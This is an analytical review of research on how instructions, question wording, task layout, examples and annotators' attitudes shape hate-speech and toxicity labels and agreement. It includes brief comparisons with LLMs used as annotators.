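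They then had annotators judge 1,351 tweets, with five annotators per tweet for each version of the task. In the basic version, 110 annotators saw only the tweet. In another, 143 annotators also saw its dialect, as estimated by software from the words used. In a third version, 81 annotators learned the writer's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Everyone said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". For tweets in African American English, the shares of "yes" were:

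| Information given | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

To test these differences, Sap and colleagues counted each "maybe" as half a "yes". Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race had a significant effect on ratings of whether it offended the annotators themselves.

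This is weaker evidence than Röttger's experiment. Each version had its own annotators, but Sap and colleagues don't describe assigning them at random. Annotators could also label as many tweets as they wished, so a few prolific ones may have had a lot of influence, especially in the race version, where 81 people supplied more than 6,700 judgments. The comparison covers only tweets in African American English, so it can't show whether annotators became more lenient about everything.

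Besides giving a fact about the writer, the instructions told annotators that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and named two expressions considered harmless in African American English. The race version also included worked examples, two of them tweets by Black writers marked as not toxic. In effect, the instructions gave annotators a rule and showed them how to apply it. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and Sap and colleagues raise the possibility that some annotators didn't want to seem prejudiced.

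Even so, the result suggests that instructions can affect answers to a question about personal opinion. The question "offensive to you" leaves the answer entirely to the annotator, yet the share of "yes" answers fell by a third when the instructions mentioned race. Some annotators may have misread the dialect at first and felt differently once they understood it. Others may have reported what they thought a fair-minded person ought to feel, and the labels would look the same in both cases.

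### Detailed rules with trained annotators

There appears to be no direct replication of Röttger and colleagues' experiment as of late 2026. The most similar later comparison, in Hou's *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), used 400 tweets, again from Davidson's collection. Two annotators simply said whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. Two others followed a scoring system under which a tweet is toxic only if it explicitly targets someone else and is aggressive. An insult or slur adds one point to the aggression score, and each intensifier, such as a rhetorical question or an imperative, adds half a point. If there is no insult or other aggressive element to intensify, the total is zero.

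The pair without criteria agreed on 76.5% of tweets, with a Cohen's kappa (a version for two annotators) of 0.52. The pair with criteria agreed on 92.5%, with a kappa of 0.75. The gain looks similar to Röttger's, but it can't all be attributed to the scoring system. One annotator without criteria studied marketing and the other linguistics, while both annotators with criteria were linguistics students with five hours of training each. One of the trained annotators also mentions a group discussion. With two people per condition, a single careful or careless person could change the result.

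Hou's agreement figures also imply that the trained annotators called about 82% of the tweets toxic, and the other two about 54% and 66%. (A share of 18% would fit the trained pair's kappa for toxicity equally well, but not their figures for targeting and aggression.) So the average seems to have risen by about 20 points here, compared with a change of three in Röttger's experiment. The increase is surprising because Hou designed the criteria partly to stop annotators from mistaking casual and minority language for abuse. The criteria do have that effect on the two tweets that Hou works through, because neither targets anyone. Over the whole set they may have had the opposite effect, although differences between the annotators could also explain the gap.

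A much larger project gives some idea of how well annotators agree when they use detailed rules routinely. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, including Röttger, 2026), 36 trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, following a written protocol based on Twitter's policy. Three people labeled each tweet. Kappa was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

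Most of the difference between this 0.50 and Röttger's 0.78 could come from the tweets. Röttger's experiment used posts that people had already found hard to classify. Tonneau and colleagues sampled a full day of Twitter, on which only about 0.3% of tweets were hateful. In *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets and two of the three on another 6.4%. About 95.5% of pairs therefore agreed, slightly more than in Röttger's guidelines group. Kappa is lower because nearly all the tweets are neutral, which makes chance agreement very high. Other projects shouldn't expect to reach 0.78, and a 0.50 on ordinary tweets doesn't mean their guidelines failed.

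The closest recent test with random assignment is Wessel and colleagues' experiment on media bias. Every annotator worked from a definition, yet agreement among people with the same definition was low for three of the four kinds of bias. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for political bias, but 0.18 for context, 0.17 for language and 0.11 for gender. Each annotator rated their agreement with a statement that began "In my opinion", so they had a definition to apply but were also asked for their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues would presumably call this the undesirable middle ground between descriptive and prescriptive labeling.

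### Agreement is not validity

Röttger and colleagues conclude that detailed guidelines can get annotators to "apply a specified belief rather than their subjective view". A kappa of 0.78 is good evidence that the annotators shared a standard, but not direct evidence that it was the one the guidelines specified, because the experiment compares annotators with one another and not with a set of correct answers.

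Annotators who flag every post containing a slur will agree almost perfectly, but they will also flag people who quote a slur to condemn it and miss attacks that use polite words. To find out whether this happened, the people who wrote the guidelines could label the 200 posts themselves and compare their labels with the annotators'. The test would reveal more if it also included posts for which the rule conflicts with most people's feelings, such as the one calling journalists vermin.

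A shared shortcut of this kind may account for part of the agreement. But it would have to come from the guidelines, since the short-definition group didn't find one. The guidelines would therefore still control the labels, though not in the way their writers intended.

Hou's results show that high agreement between annotators doesn't establish that their labels are correct. The two trained annotators agreed closely with each other, but their labels agreed with the original ones for the same tweets slightly less than chance would predict (kappas of −0.09 and −0.04). At least one set of labels must be a poor measure of whatever Hou means by toxicity, and the trained pair's high kappa doesn't show that the original set is the poor one. Hou nevertheless treats higher agreement as a sign that prescriptive labeling suits the task better and reduces bias. Showing that it reduces bias would require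 comparing the labels for different dialects with some independent standard.

Röttger and colleagues don't claim that agreement guarantees quality, and they expect project managers to look for mistakes as well and have experts correct them. Tonneau and colleagues did much of this. They planted four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if an annotator missed one. The first author also reviewed every tweet that anyone had labeled hateful and corrected the label if necessary. This makes the labels more faithful to the policy as that author understood it, but it also means that one person made the final decision about what counted as hate.

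### What the experiment says about attitudes

Röttger and colleagues recorded nothing about their annotators' backgrounds or beliefs except gender, so their experiment can't directly test the latitude hypothesis, though agreement as high as 94% does limit how far two camps of annotators could differ. Other researchers have surveyed annotators' attitudes, but without varying the instructions.

Suppose the twenty annotators in the guidelines group belong to two camps of ten, say liberals and conservatives. The gap between the camps' flag rates would be largest if the camps opposed each other completely on some posts and everyone agreed on the rest. When a post splits the annotators ten to ten, 53% of pairs disagree. Only 6.3% of pairs disagreed on average, so at most 12% of the posts could have split this way, and the camps' flag rates could have differed by at most about 12 points.

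The ceiling on the gap is much higher in the personal-judgment group. If 20% of all labels were "hateful", one camp could have flagged about 40% of the posts and the other none. So a large gap between equal camps was possible under personal judgment but not under the guidelines. Nobody measured the gap, so we don't know whether the guidelines reduced it, and it could have been small from the start. The ceiling is also looser for small factions, so one or two annotators with unusual views could have differed from the rest by much more than 12 points.

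This fits the latitude hypothesis without confirming it.

### Gaps in the rules, and who writes them

Some disagreement remained even with the detailed guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues expected. Hou's trained annotators applied the scoring table for aggression consistently (a kappa of 0.84) but agreed less on whether a tweet targeted anyone (0.59). One annotator explained that targeting could sometimes go either way because a tweet may contain several sentences. Because some personal judgment always remains, Röttger and colleagues recommend annotators with diverse backgrounds and experiences even for prescriptive labeling. This is sensible, since the choice of annotators still matters when there are written rules.

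A more basic objection is that guidelines can make annotators consistent only by making them follow somebody's view. Hou's scoring table and Sap and colleagues' instructions both mention the same racial slur, in the form that many Black speakers use casually among themselves. Hou gives it a full point for aggression, though a tweet must also target someone to be toxic. Sap and colleagues told annotators that it is considered harmless in African American English. Annotators could follow either instruction consistently, but a model trained on their labels would treat Black writers differently depending on which instruction the researchers had chosen.

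Röttger and colleagues' main defense is that people can at least inspect a written rule and object to it. Readers can see in Hou's table exactly how many points the slur scores, and can argue that the number is wrong. They can't argue that way with the unstated reasons of twenty people who each used their own judgment. I find this defense persuasive, but it depends on people being able to read the rules.

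Röttger and colleagues published their guidelines alongside the labels. In their survey of eleven datasets, they note that Founta and colleagues, who created a large collection of abusive tweets, refined their definitions over several rounds but never shared comprehensive guidelines.

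## Asking for facts, asking for a verdict, and rearranging the task

A project can ask annotators different questions about the same rule, and the violations they identify may depend on which question it asks. Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. The manager could ask annotators "Is this dog large?" and count every "yes" as a violation, or show them the ban and ask "Does this dog break the rule?" The first question is factual, about whether a feature is present, while the second is normative and calls for a verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two kinds of question produce different violations, even though logically they should produce the same ones, since a dog breaks this rule exactly when it is large.

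### One rule, two questions

The researchers invented four codes, modeled on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines. Each code lists three features, and an item violates the code if it has any one of them.

| Code | Features that break it | Drop in violations when annotators gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
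| Meals | High sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments. Twenty annotators per item said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If an annotator marked any feature as present, the researchers recorded that annotator's response as a violation. Another twenty annotators read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then indicated which features justified their answer. Each method produced 40,000 judgments per code.

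Under all four codes, annotators found fewer violations when asked for a verdict. For 11 of the 12 underlying features, annotators who knew the code were also less likely to say the feature was present.

Part of the drop in violations may come from combining three factual answers with "or", which lets small doubts add up. If an annotator has a 10% chance of ticking each of three doubtful features, the chance of ticking at least one is 27%, while someone judging the whole item might reasonably find nothing wrong with it. This can't explain why annotators ticked the individual features less often.

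Balagopalan and colleagues also report absolute differences, which ignore direction, of about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. These overstate the effect because they include differences due to chance. On an item that divides people evenly, two groups of 20 from the same pool will differ by 12.5 points on average by chance. The drops in the table are the better measure because chance differences go in both directions and largely cancel out.

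The researchers did not strictly randomize annotators across conditions. They released batches for each condition one after another on Mechanical Turk, and blocked anyone who had worked on one condition from the others for the same code. The verdict task took longer and paid slightly more. The 3,373 participants came from the United States and Canada, and the difference between the questions remained when the researchers controlled for age and gender, though they had that information for only some of the annotators. Slight differences in who was recruited probably don't explain a drop under all four codes, but the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

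### Contested items and added context

The effect was much stronger on some items than on others. The researchers tested each item separately and found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. With 20 people on each side, such a test detects only large differences, around 30 points on an evenly divided item, so 37.8% is a strikingly high share. The 3.5% for comments is no more than chance would produce, because a test with a 5% threshold can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference. The evidence that the question matters for comments comes from the average over all of them.

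For meals, the share of items with a significant difference rose to 63% among contested items, meaning those on which at least 20% of the annotators who answered the factual questions disagreed with the rest. This is partly because a salad that nobody flags under the factual questions can't lose any flags under the verdict question. Comments were again the exception. The share was 4.9% for uncontested comments and 3.5% for all comments, so it must have been below 3.5% for contested ones. Since comments are the closest of the four to hate speech, the meal results may not carry over to it.

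Annotators who see a dress code know that the clothes are for an office or school, so they may judge "high skin exposure" by a different standard from someone thinking of a night out. To test this, the researchers added a third condition that paired the factual questions with a sentence of context, for example that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school, or that the dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The answers still differed significantly from the verdicts under every code. For meals and dogs, where the original effect was largest, the context made no significant difference. Up to half of the contested items still had significantly different labels.

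When the factual questions mentioned that comments should be respectful, the share of comments with a significant difference between factual answers and verdicts rose from about 4% to 10%. So context can affect factual answers, but it doesn't reliably bring them closer to verdicts.

### Why verdicts might be more lenient

Balagopalan and colleagues consider several other explanations and reject most of them:

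- *Subjectivity.* Whether a dog is "large" is partly a matter of opinion, so annotators will disagree. But if that were all, the same proportion should call it large under either question.
- *Negative wording.* The word "violation" might put people off. When the researchers asked about compliance instead, the answers didn't change significantly.
- *Order.* Annotators might adjust the facts to fit a verdict they have already given. Asking for the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference.
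- *Prejudice.* Bias against protected groups could distort verdicts about people, but hardly verdicts about lunches and dogs.

The checks on wording and order used only a subsample of the items, so they could have missed small effects, but they make it unlikely that wording or order explains a drop of 15 to 20 points.

The explanation they favor is that people attach a different cost to mistakes. Calling a medium-sized dog large is just a poor description, but wrongly finding that it breaks the rules could harm its owner. If so, an annotator should demand more certainty before finding a violation. Someone who wants to minimize the expected cost of errors will answer "yes" when

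$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

where $p$ is how likely they think it is that the feature is present, $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive (a wrong "yes") and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a false negative (a wrong "no"). If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a wrong "yes" is twice as bad, it rises to two thirds. An annotator who is 60% sure that the dog is large would then answer "yes" to the factual question and "no" to the verdict question, without being inconsistent.

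This explains why verdicts are more lenient and why close calls should change most, but it fits less well with the differences between the codes. The drop was smallest for clothing and comments, where the verdict affects a person most directly, and just as large for meals as for dogs, though rejecting a school lunch seems less serious than turning away someone's pet. Perhaps features such as "a significant amount of fried food" are vaguer and produce more close calls. Balagopalan concedes in MIT News' *Study*, the university's article about the research, that they "didn't explicitly test why this happens". A fairly direct test would be to tell annotators that a violation leads either to a friendly reminder or to eviction. If the consequences of a verdict make annotators lenient, they should find fewer violations under the harsher penalty.

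Annotators might also disagree with the rule. Someone who thinks it absurd to ban a dog for an untidy coat can describe the coat accurately when asked a factual question, but may hesitate to find a violation. A verdict question would then give annotators more latitude than a factual one under the same written rule, because they can decide how strictly to enforce it. The researchers collected annotators' age and gender but not their opinions of the codes, so the experiment can't show whether annotators were judging the rule or merely being cautious. The difference matters when choosing an annotator pool. If annotators are merely cautious, most pools should lean the same way, but if they are judging the rule, a pool that likes it will find more violations than one that doesn't.

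Balagopalan and colleagues expect verdicts to vary between groups, cultures and periods, and they call for representative participation. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from their main result, which is an average difference between answers to two questions, not between groups.

Ross and colleagues' survey about German tweets is consistent with the main result, since participants who weren't given a definition were also more likely to call a tweet hate speech than to say Twitter should ban it.

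### Two meanings of "descriptive"

Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual condition "descriptive" and the verdict condition "normative", terms that are easy to confuse with Röttger and colleagues' descriptive and prescriptive paradigms. They conclude that *both* of Röttger's paradigms are descriptive in their sense. Both questions in Röttger's experiment ask whether a post has a certain property, not whether it breaks a platform's rules.

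Röttger and colleagues distinguish whose standard the annotator should use, the annotator's own or the one in the guidelines, while Balagopalan and colleagues distinguish what the annotator has to decide, whether a feature is present or whether there has been a violation. A project could ask either "Is this comment obscene?" or "Does this comment break our rule against obscenity?", and could do so with 20 pages of guidelines on what counts as obscene or with none.

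In practice, a factual question can be hard to separate from a verdict. A post that meets Meta's definition of hateful conduct breaks Meta's policy, and an annotator who knows this may treat a question about the definition as a question about removal. Which question annotators think they are answering probably depends on what they believe will happen to the post. Röttger's experiment didn't vary this, so we can't tell whether the guidelines group would have been more lenient if the prompt had mentioned taking posts down.

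### What classifiers learned from the two kinds of label

The difference matters because developers often collect factual labels and use them to enforce rules. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of Perspective API, whose scores websites use to moderate posts.

The researchers trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using verdicts as the correct answers. They used ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text, both ordinary choices at the time but small by current standards. Under all four codes, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate than those trained on verdicts and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20 to 40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50 to 95% of it.

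For comments, switching from factual to verdict labels raised ALBERT's accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from keeping the factual labels and replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT. However, the results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

The comparison with noise is useful for judging the size of the problem but misleading about its nature. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors because they partly cancel out, but the errors here are mostly in the same direction, so more factual labels would only teach the classifier the harsher standard more precisely.

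Calling them errors also assumes that the verdicts are right. A classifier trained on factual labels would presumably have done better if scored against them. A school that wants its meal policy applied exactly as written might prefer that classifier and regard the annotators' leniency as the mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues accept that it's an open question whether people should establish the facts and then apply the rule, or reach a judgment and then justify it. They note that juries usually deliver a verdict without reporting their factual findings.

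The accuracy figures are for these classifiers and may not hold for a modern language model that reads the policy before judging a post. The difference in the human labels doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Five layouts for one hate-speech task

Labels can also shift when the definitions and questions stay the same and only the arrangement of the screens changes. *Annotation Sensitivity* tested this on 3,000 tweets from Davidson's collection. In late 2022, the researchers recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, and three people labeled each tweet in each layout. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could be labeled as both.

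| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

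The share of tweets labeled as hate speech varied by nearly 7 percentage points, and the share labeled offensive by more than 7. Röttger's detailed guidelines appear to have lowered the share of "hateful" labels by only about 3 points, though they greatly changed which posts received that label. A dataset's creators could publish their full definitions and still leave out something that affects how much hate speech they find.

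Layout A produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and the team suspects it's also the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. The team suggests that some annotators ticked the first box that seemed good enough and moved on, or that seeing the two categories side by side may have led annotators to exaggerate the distinction. The team can't tell which, and says it should have included a sixth layout with the boxes in reverse order.

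The effect of using one screen may not have a consistent direction. *Annotation Sensitivity* summarizes an earlier experiment by four of the same researchers, in which annotators labeled 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both labels were on one screen. When each label had its own screen, they labeled 35.4% as offensive if the hate-speech question came first and 33.8% if it came second. In that experiment, one screen produced more offensive labels, not fewer. It would therefore be hard to know which way to adjust an existing dataset to correct for its layout.

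Question order had a more consistent effect. In the earlier experiment, annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The later experiment found an effect in the same direction in both comparisons, B with C and D with E, but the differences were under 2 percentage points. The team reports a t statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference between B and C, which seems too high. A plain comparison of two sets of 9,000 labels gives about 2, and accounting for each annotator having supplied around 50 labels would normally lower it further. The order effect may occur because annotators who can't yet mark a tweet as offensive use the hate-speech label to register their disapproval.

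Beck reports that annotators chose "hateful" and "offensive" slightly less often as a session went on. This decline may also play a part in layouts D and E, where annotators went through their tweets twice. Both labels were less common in the second pass, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. But even in the second pass, hate-speech labels were more common than in any layout that dealt with one tweet at a time, which fatigue alone can't explain. People may see more hate speech when they go through a run of tweets looking only for it.

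### Which tweets, or how many?

An overall share doesn't show whether annotators applied a label to the same tweets in each layout, so the team compared each tweet's majority label across layouts. Krippendorff's alpha between layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. This seemingly poor agreement can't be attributed to the layouts alone. Majorities of three are unstable, so three new annotators using the *same* layout would also have produced different majorities, and the experiment didn't repeat a layout to measure this variation.

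Results from the trained models suggest that the layouts mostly changed how readily annotators used a label, and had less effect on which tweets seemed worst. The team trained BERT separately on the labels from each layout and tested it on new tweets with labels from all five. The chance that a model scored a randomly chosen hateful tweet above a randomly chosen non-hateful one ranged only from 79.4% to 80.6%, so the layout used for training made little difference to how well the models ranked tweets. The models' yes/no predictions for hate speech also agreed better than the labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84, presumably because training averages out some of the annotators' quirks.

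Models trained and tested on the same layout did no better than models tested on a different one. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, however, performance depended heavily on whether annotators had answered the same question for the training and test labels. A developer with limited time should therefore focus on the question before the layout. The layout matters more to someone estimating how common hate speech is, because the share itself must be right.

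*Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) also compares two annotation methods, outside hate speech. Annotators who inserted a connecting word and annotators who wrote a question and answer produced different labels for the same 1,200 links between sentences, though the annotators were selected separately for each method.

### The same tweets, labeled by language models

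Many projects now replace human annotators with language models, which don't get bored. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They kept the definitions fixed and varied three things: whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together (and in which order) or separately, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

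When a model repeated the same design, its labels were very consistent, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets that a model labeled as hate speech or offensive typically had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points across designs. Across the human layouts, the standard deviation was 2.7 points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody asked the human annotators to work in batches of six or to state their confidence, and batching had one of the largest effects. Batching lowered the share of offensive labels by 5.9 points on average. It raised the share of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four.

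Since a model starts each request afresh, the results show that the arrangement of a task can affect labels even without fatigue. Fatigue may still have affected the human annotators.

Reiter and colleagues also compare the effects of the design and the choice of model, which resembles the choice between changing the instructions and changing the annotators. Even with the same tweets, definitions and models, which mattered more depended on the label. By their published intervals, the design accounted for about three times as much variance as the choice of model for offensive language. For hate speech, the choice of model accounted for about one and a half times as much as the design.

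### Examples in the instructions

Most instructions include examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) shows that examples affected people who were writing test questions for language models. People often cite it as evidence that examples bias annotators, though its participants didn't label anything.

The researchers examined 14 question datasets and the instructions given to the people who wrote the questions. On average, about 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared a pattern of a few words, and about 61% of the questions people wrote contained the same pattern. In one dataset, "What is the name" or a close variant appeared in 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the questions.

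By itself, this could mean that the examples and the questions both reflect the most natural way to ask, since "how long" is an obvious way to begin a question about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students in the field to write questions for two of the datasets, from instructions with and without examples. With examples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% without. For the other dataset, the shares using "What is the name" were 32% and 8%. The test is tiny, but the large differences suggest that the examples strengthened habits people already had.

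These figures shouldn't be applied to labeling, because an annotator choosing between "hateful" and "not hateful" can't copy an example's wording as a writer can. Examples could still influence labels by suggesting where the boundary lies. For instance, annotators in the *Annotation Sensitivity* experiment saw a tutorial that included a tweet using a slur while objecting to a team's name, and they were told that it was offensive but not hate speech. An annotator who remembers that tweet may be more forgiving of others that mention slurs. Everyone saw the same tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

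Parmar and colleagues' result applies more directly to chatbot projects in which annotators write the requests or the model answers. If the instructions give three polite refusals as examples of good answers, annotators may well write more refusals, even if no guideline calls for them.

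## Annotators' attitudes and toxicity labels under unchanged instructions

Many researchers give all their annotators the same instructions, measure the annotators' beliefs with questionnaires, and check whether those beliefs predict the labels. In 2022, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues did this for racist beliefs and political views in *Annotators with Attitudes*. Maarten Sap had also led the 2019 experiment in which researchers told annotators about a writer's dialect or race.

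*Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024), which reused the data, describes two samples from Mechanical Turk. In one, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with about six ratings per post. In the other, 641 annotators of varied race, gender and politics all rated the same 12 posts, which provides enough ratings per post to compare groups. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) gives the number of posts in the second sample as 15.

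The posts were anti-Black, vulgar, or apparently written in African American English. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) notes that the questionnaires covered political and linguistic ideology as well as racist beliefs.

Annotators answered the question "How toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive does this post seem to you?" by choosing one of five answers from "Not at all" to "Very much so". In a variant, they rated how the post might seem to anyone. The wording leaves almost everything to the annotator, because it lists four different qualities without defining them and covers only how the post seems. In the version that Hu and Collier reproduce, a note says the purpose is to understand how offense shows up in language, not to make statements about the posts' content. Some annotators may therefore have paid more attention to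 wording than to the message, but the note doesn't define what counts as toxic. If the latitude hypothesis is right, attitudes should affect labels most under questions like this one.

Annotators' attitudes were related to their toxicity labels, but the direction varied by type of post. Conservative annotators were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern for annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs. Black annotators rated anti-Black posts as slightly more toxic than white annotators did. Sap's team also expected Black annotators to rate posts in African American English as less toxic, but found no evidence of this.

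### How much the traits explain

In the sample with many posts, Hu and Collier estimated that annotators' demographics and attitudes together explained 4.5% of the variance in ratings and differences between the posts explained about 57%, leaving 39% unexplained by either.

The 4.5% figure understates how much of the disagreement the traits explain, because the total variance includes differences between posts, and annotators can only disagree about the same post. With those differences removed, the traits explain about a tenth of the variance. If a single trait split the annotators into two equal groups and explained 4.5% of the total variance, the groups' averages would be 0.42 standard deviations apart, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

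It may also be an underestimate, because Hu and Collier's model gives each trait the same effect on every post. Suppose conservatives rate anti-Black posts half a point lower than liberals do, and posts in African American English half a point higher. If the data has equal numbers of each kind of post, the two groups' average ratings are the same, and politics explains none of the variance in the model. Such cancellation could partly explain why, in a subset of the data, leaving out political leaning reduced the explained variance by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.75 for gender.

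In the ten labeling datasets that Hu and Collier analyzed, annotators' recorded traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in their labels. In a survey of American voters, similar information explained 72% of the variance in presidential votes.

### Sexist tweets

Hettiachchi and colleagues studied misogynistic hate speech. Their 109 American annotators labeled tweets sent to seven public figures. In the first round, each annotator marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. In the second, they labeled 15 different tweets and could choose among five kinds of hate speech, each with a description and examples, or "not hate speech". They then filled in questionnaires on personality, moral identity and sexism. The table shows how strongly some of the scores correlated with the share of tweets an annotator called hateful:

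| Trait | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity (acting on one's principles) | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Benevolent sexism (e.g. believing women need protection) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Hostile sexism | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | −0.26 | −0.47 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.22 | −0.48 |

Annotators who think women need protection flagged more tweets, which makes sense. More surprisingly, hostile sexism made little difference, and right-leaning annotators flagged more tweets than left-leaning ones (41.5% to 28.9% in the first round and 68.1% to 45.4% in the second).

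Carelessness may explain part of this. Experts had judged 90 of the 140 tweets not hateful, so an annotator who always chose "not hate speech" would have agreed with them about 64% of the time. Right-leaning annotators agreed with the experts 62.6% of the time in the first round and 53.6% in the second, and those in the political center did worse. Someone clicking at random would flag half the tweets as hate speech in the first round but five sixths in the second, where five of the six options were kinds of hate speech. Random clicking would also fit the negative correlation with conscientiousness and its increase in the second round. The researchers excluded nine people who failed attention checks, but there were only two checks, too few to catch every careless annotator.

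Hettiachchi and colleagues explain the result for moral integrity differently. Annotators who scored high on this trait agreed less with the experts. The researchers suggest that matching the experts required people to suppress their own values, which would be harder for someone committed to acting on their principles. The questionnaire data alone can't confirm this explanation.

The political gap grew from about 13 points in the first round to 23 in the second, although the second round gave more guidance, which the latitude hypothesis predicts should narrow the gap. The gender gap seems to have shrunk. Women flagged 42.4% of tweets in the first round and men 31.4%, while the second round showed no significant difference. Both changes are weak evidence about the effect of the instructions, because the second round always came last, used different tweets, and had extra options that made a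 careless click more likely to land on hate speech. Based on the published figures, the 10-point increase in the political gap also has a standard error of up to 7 points.

### What annotators say about following rules

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other annotators, who shared their screens and talked through their decisions for about 45 minutes. All nine worked mainly for money, and most put the instructions first because clients can refuse to pay for labels they don't like. One said that being subjective was "a big no-no" for this reason. Another described something close to the latitude hypothesis. If the instructions only said to annotate hate speech, he would ask himself what he thought hate speech was, but if they gave a definition, he would follow it.

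Some annotators were less obedient. One veteran considered his experience "part of what you're paying for" and abandoned tasks that conflicted with his values. One woman said that "you follow the rules" even when you disagree, but that she sometimes stood her ground and got in trouble for it.

Another woman said past tasks had conditioned her to expect "true hate speech" to involve calls to violence, or at least more than political incorrectness. So when a researcher asks experienced annotators for their own judgment, some answers may reflect a previous client's guidelines.

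Nine interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and people may exaggerate their obedience when talking to someone who is paying them. Still, the interviews suggest that an annotator's freedom to use their own judgment depends on the risk of losing pay as well as on the wording of the rules.

### Detailed rules that did not produce agreement

Attitudes can also predict labels when the written rules are detailed. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 British annotators relabel 1,600 posts from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Under the guidelines, a post was sexist only if it both referred to women or supporters of feminism and expressed negative sentiment based on gender. Annotators were to judge the post, not its author, and were not to flag criticism of feminism as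 a theory. The instructions also included examples of posts that people often mislabel.

The annotators completed three scales. One measured authoritarianism, with items such as "What our country needs most is discipline". The second measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups, and the third hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that women exaggerate their problems. Compared with annotators who had moderate scores:

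- those high in authoritarianism had about 14 times the odds of calling a post sexist;
- those high in social dominance orientation or hostile neosexism had about a fifth of the odds.

These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for authoritarianism runs from about 2 to 90 times the odds, and the group with very high authoritarianism didn't differ significantly from the moderate one. But all three effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, while the difference between men and women did not.

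The rules seem to have had little effect on the annotators. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02, barely better than chance, although the annotators had to read and accept the instructions before starting. Röttger's annotators also had detailed guidelines but reached a kappa of 0.78, so detail alone clearly doesn't guarantee agreement. Jiang's study shows that attitudes can predict labels even when annotators are given detailed rules, but not that attitudes still matter when annotators follow those rules.

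### Attitudes compared with demographics

Several newer studies also suggest that annotators' views predict their labels better than their demographic group does. *Who and What?* reanalyzed four datasets of harmful language with a model that allows some annotators to be stricter overall than others. In two of the datasets, no trait had a clear effect by itself. In a third, annotators from many countries had completed a questionnaire on moral values. When these annotators were randomly split into two halves, the only trait with a clear effect in both was "care", the importance they place on protecting vulnerable people from harm.

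In the fourth dataset, the best predictors of toxicity labels were whether annotators were fine with seeing a particular post and whether they thought it should be removed. These are attitudes only in a weak sense. Someone who wants a post removed has practically said that it's toxic, so that answer explains little about their label.

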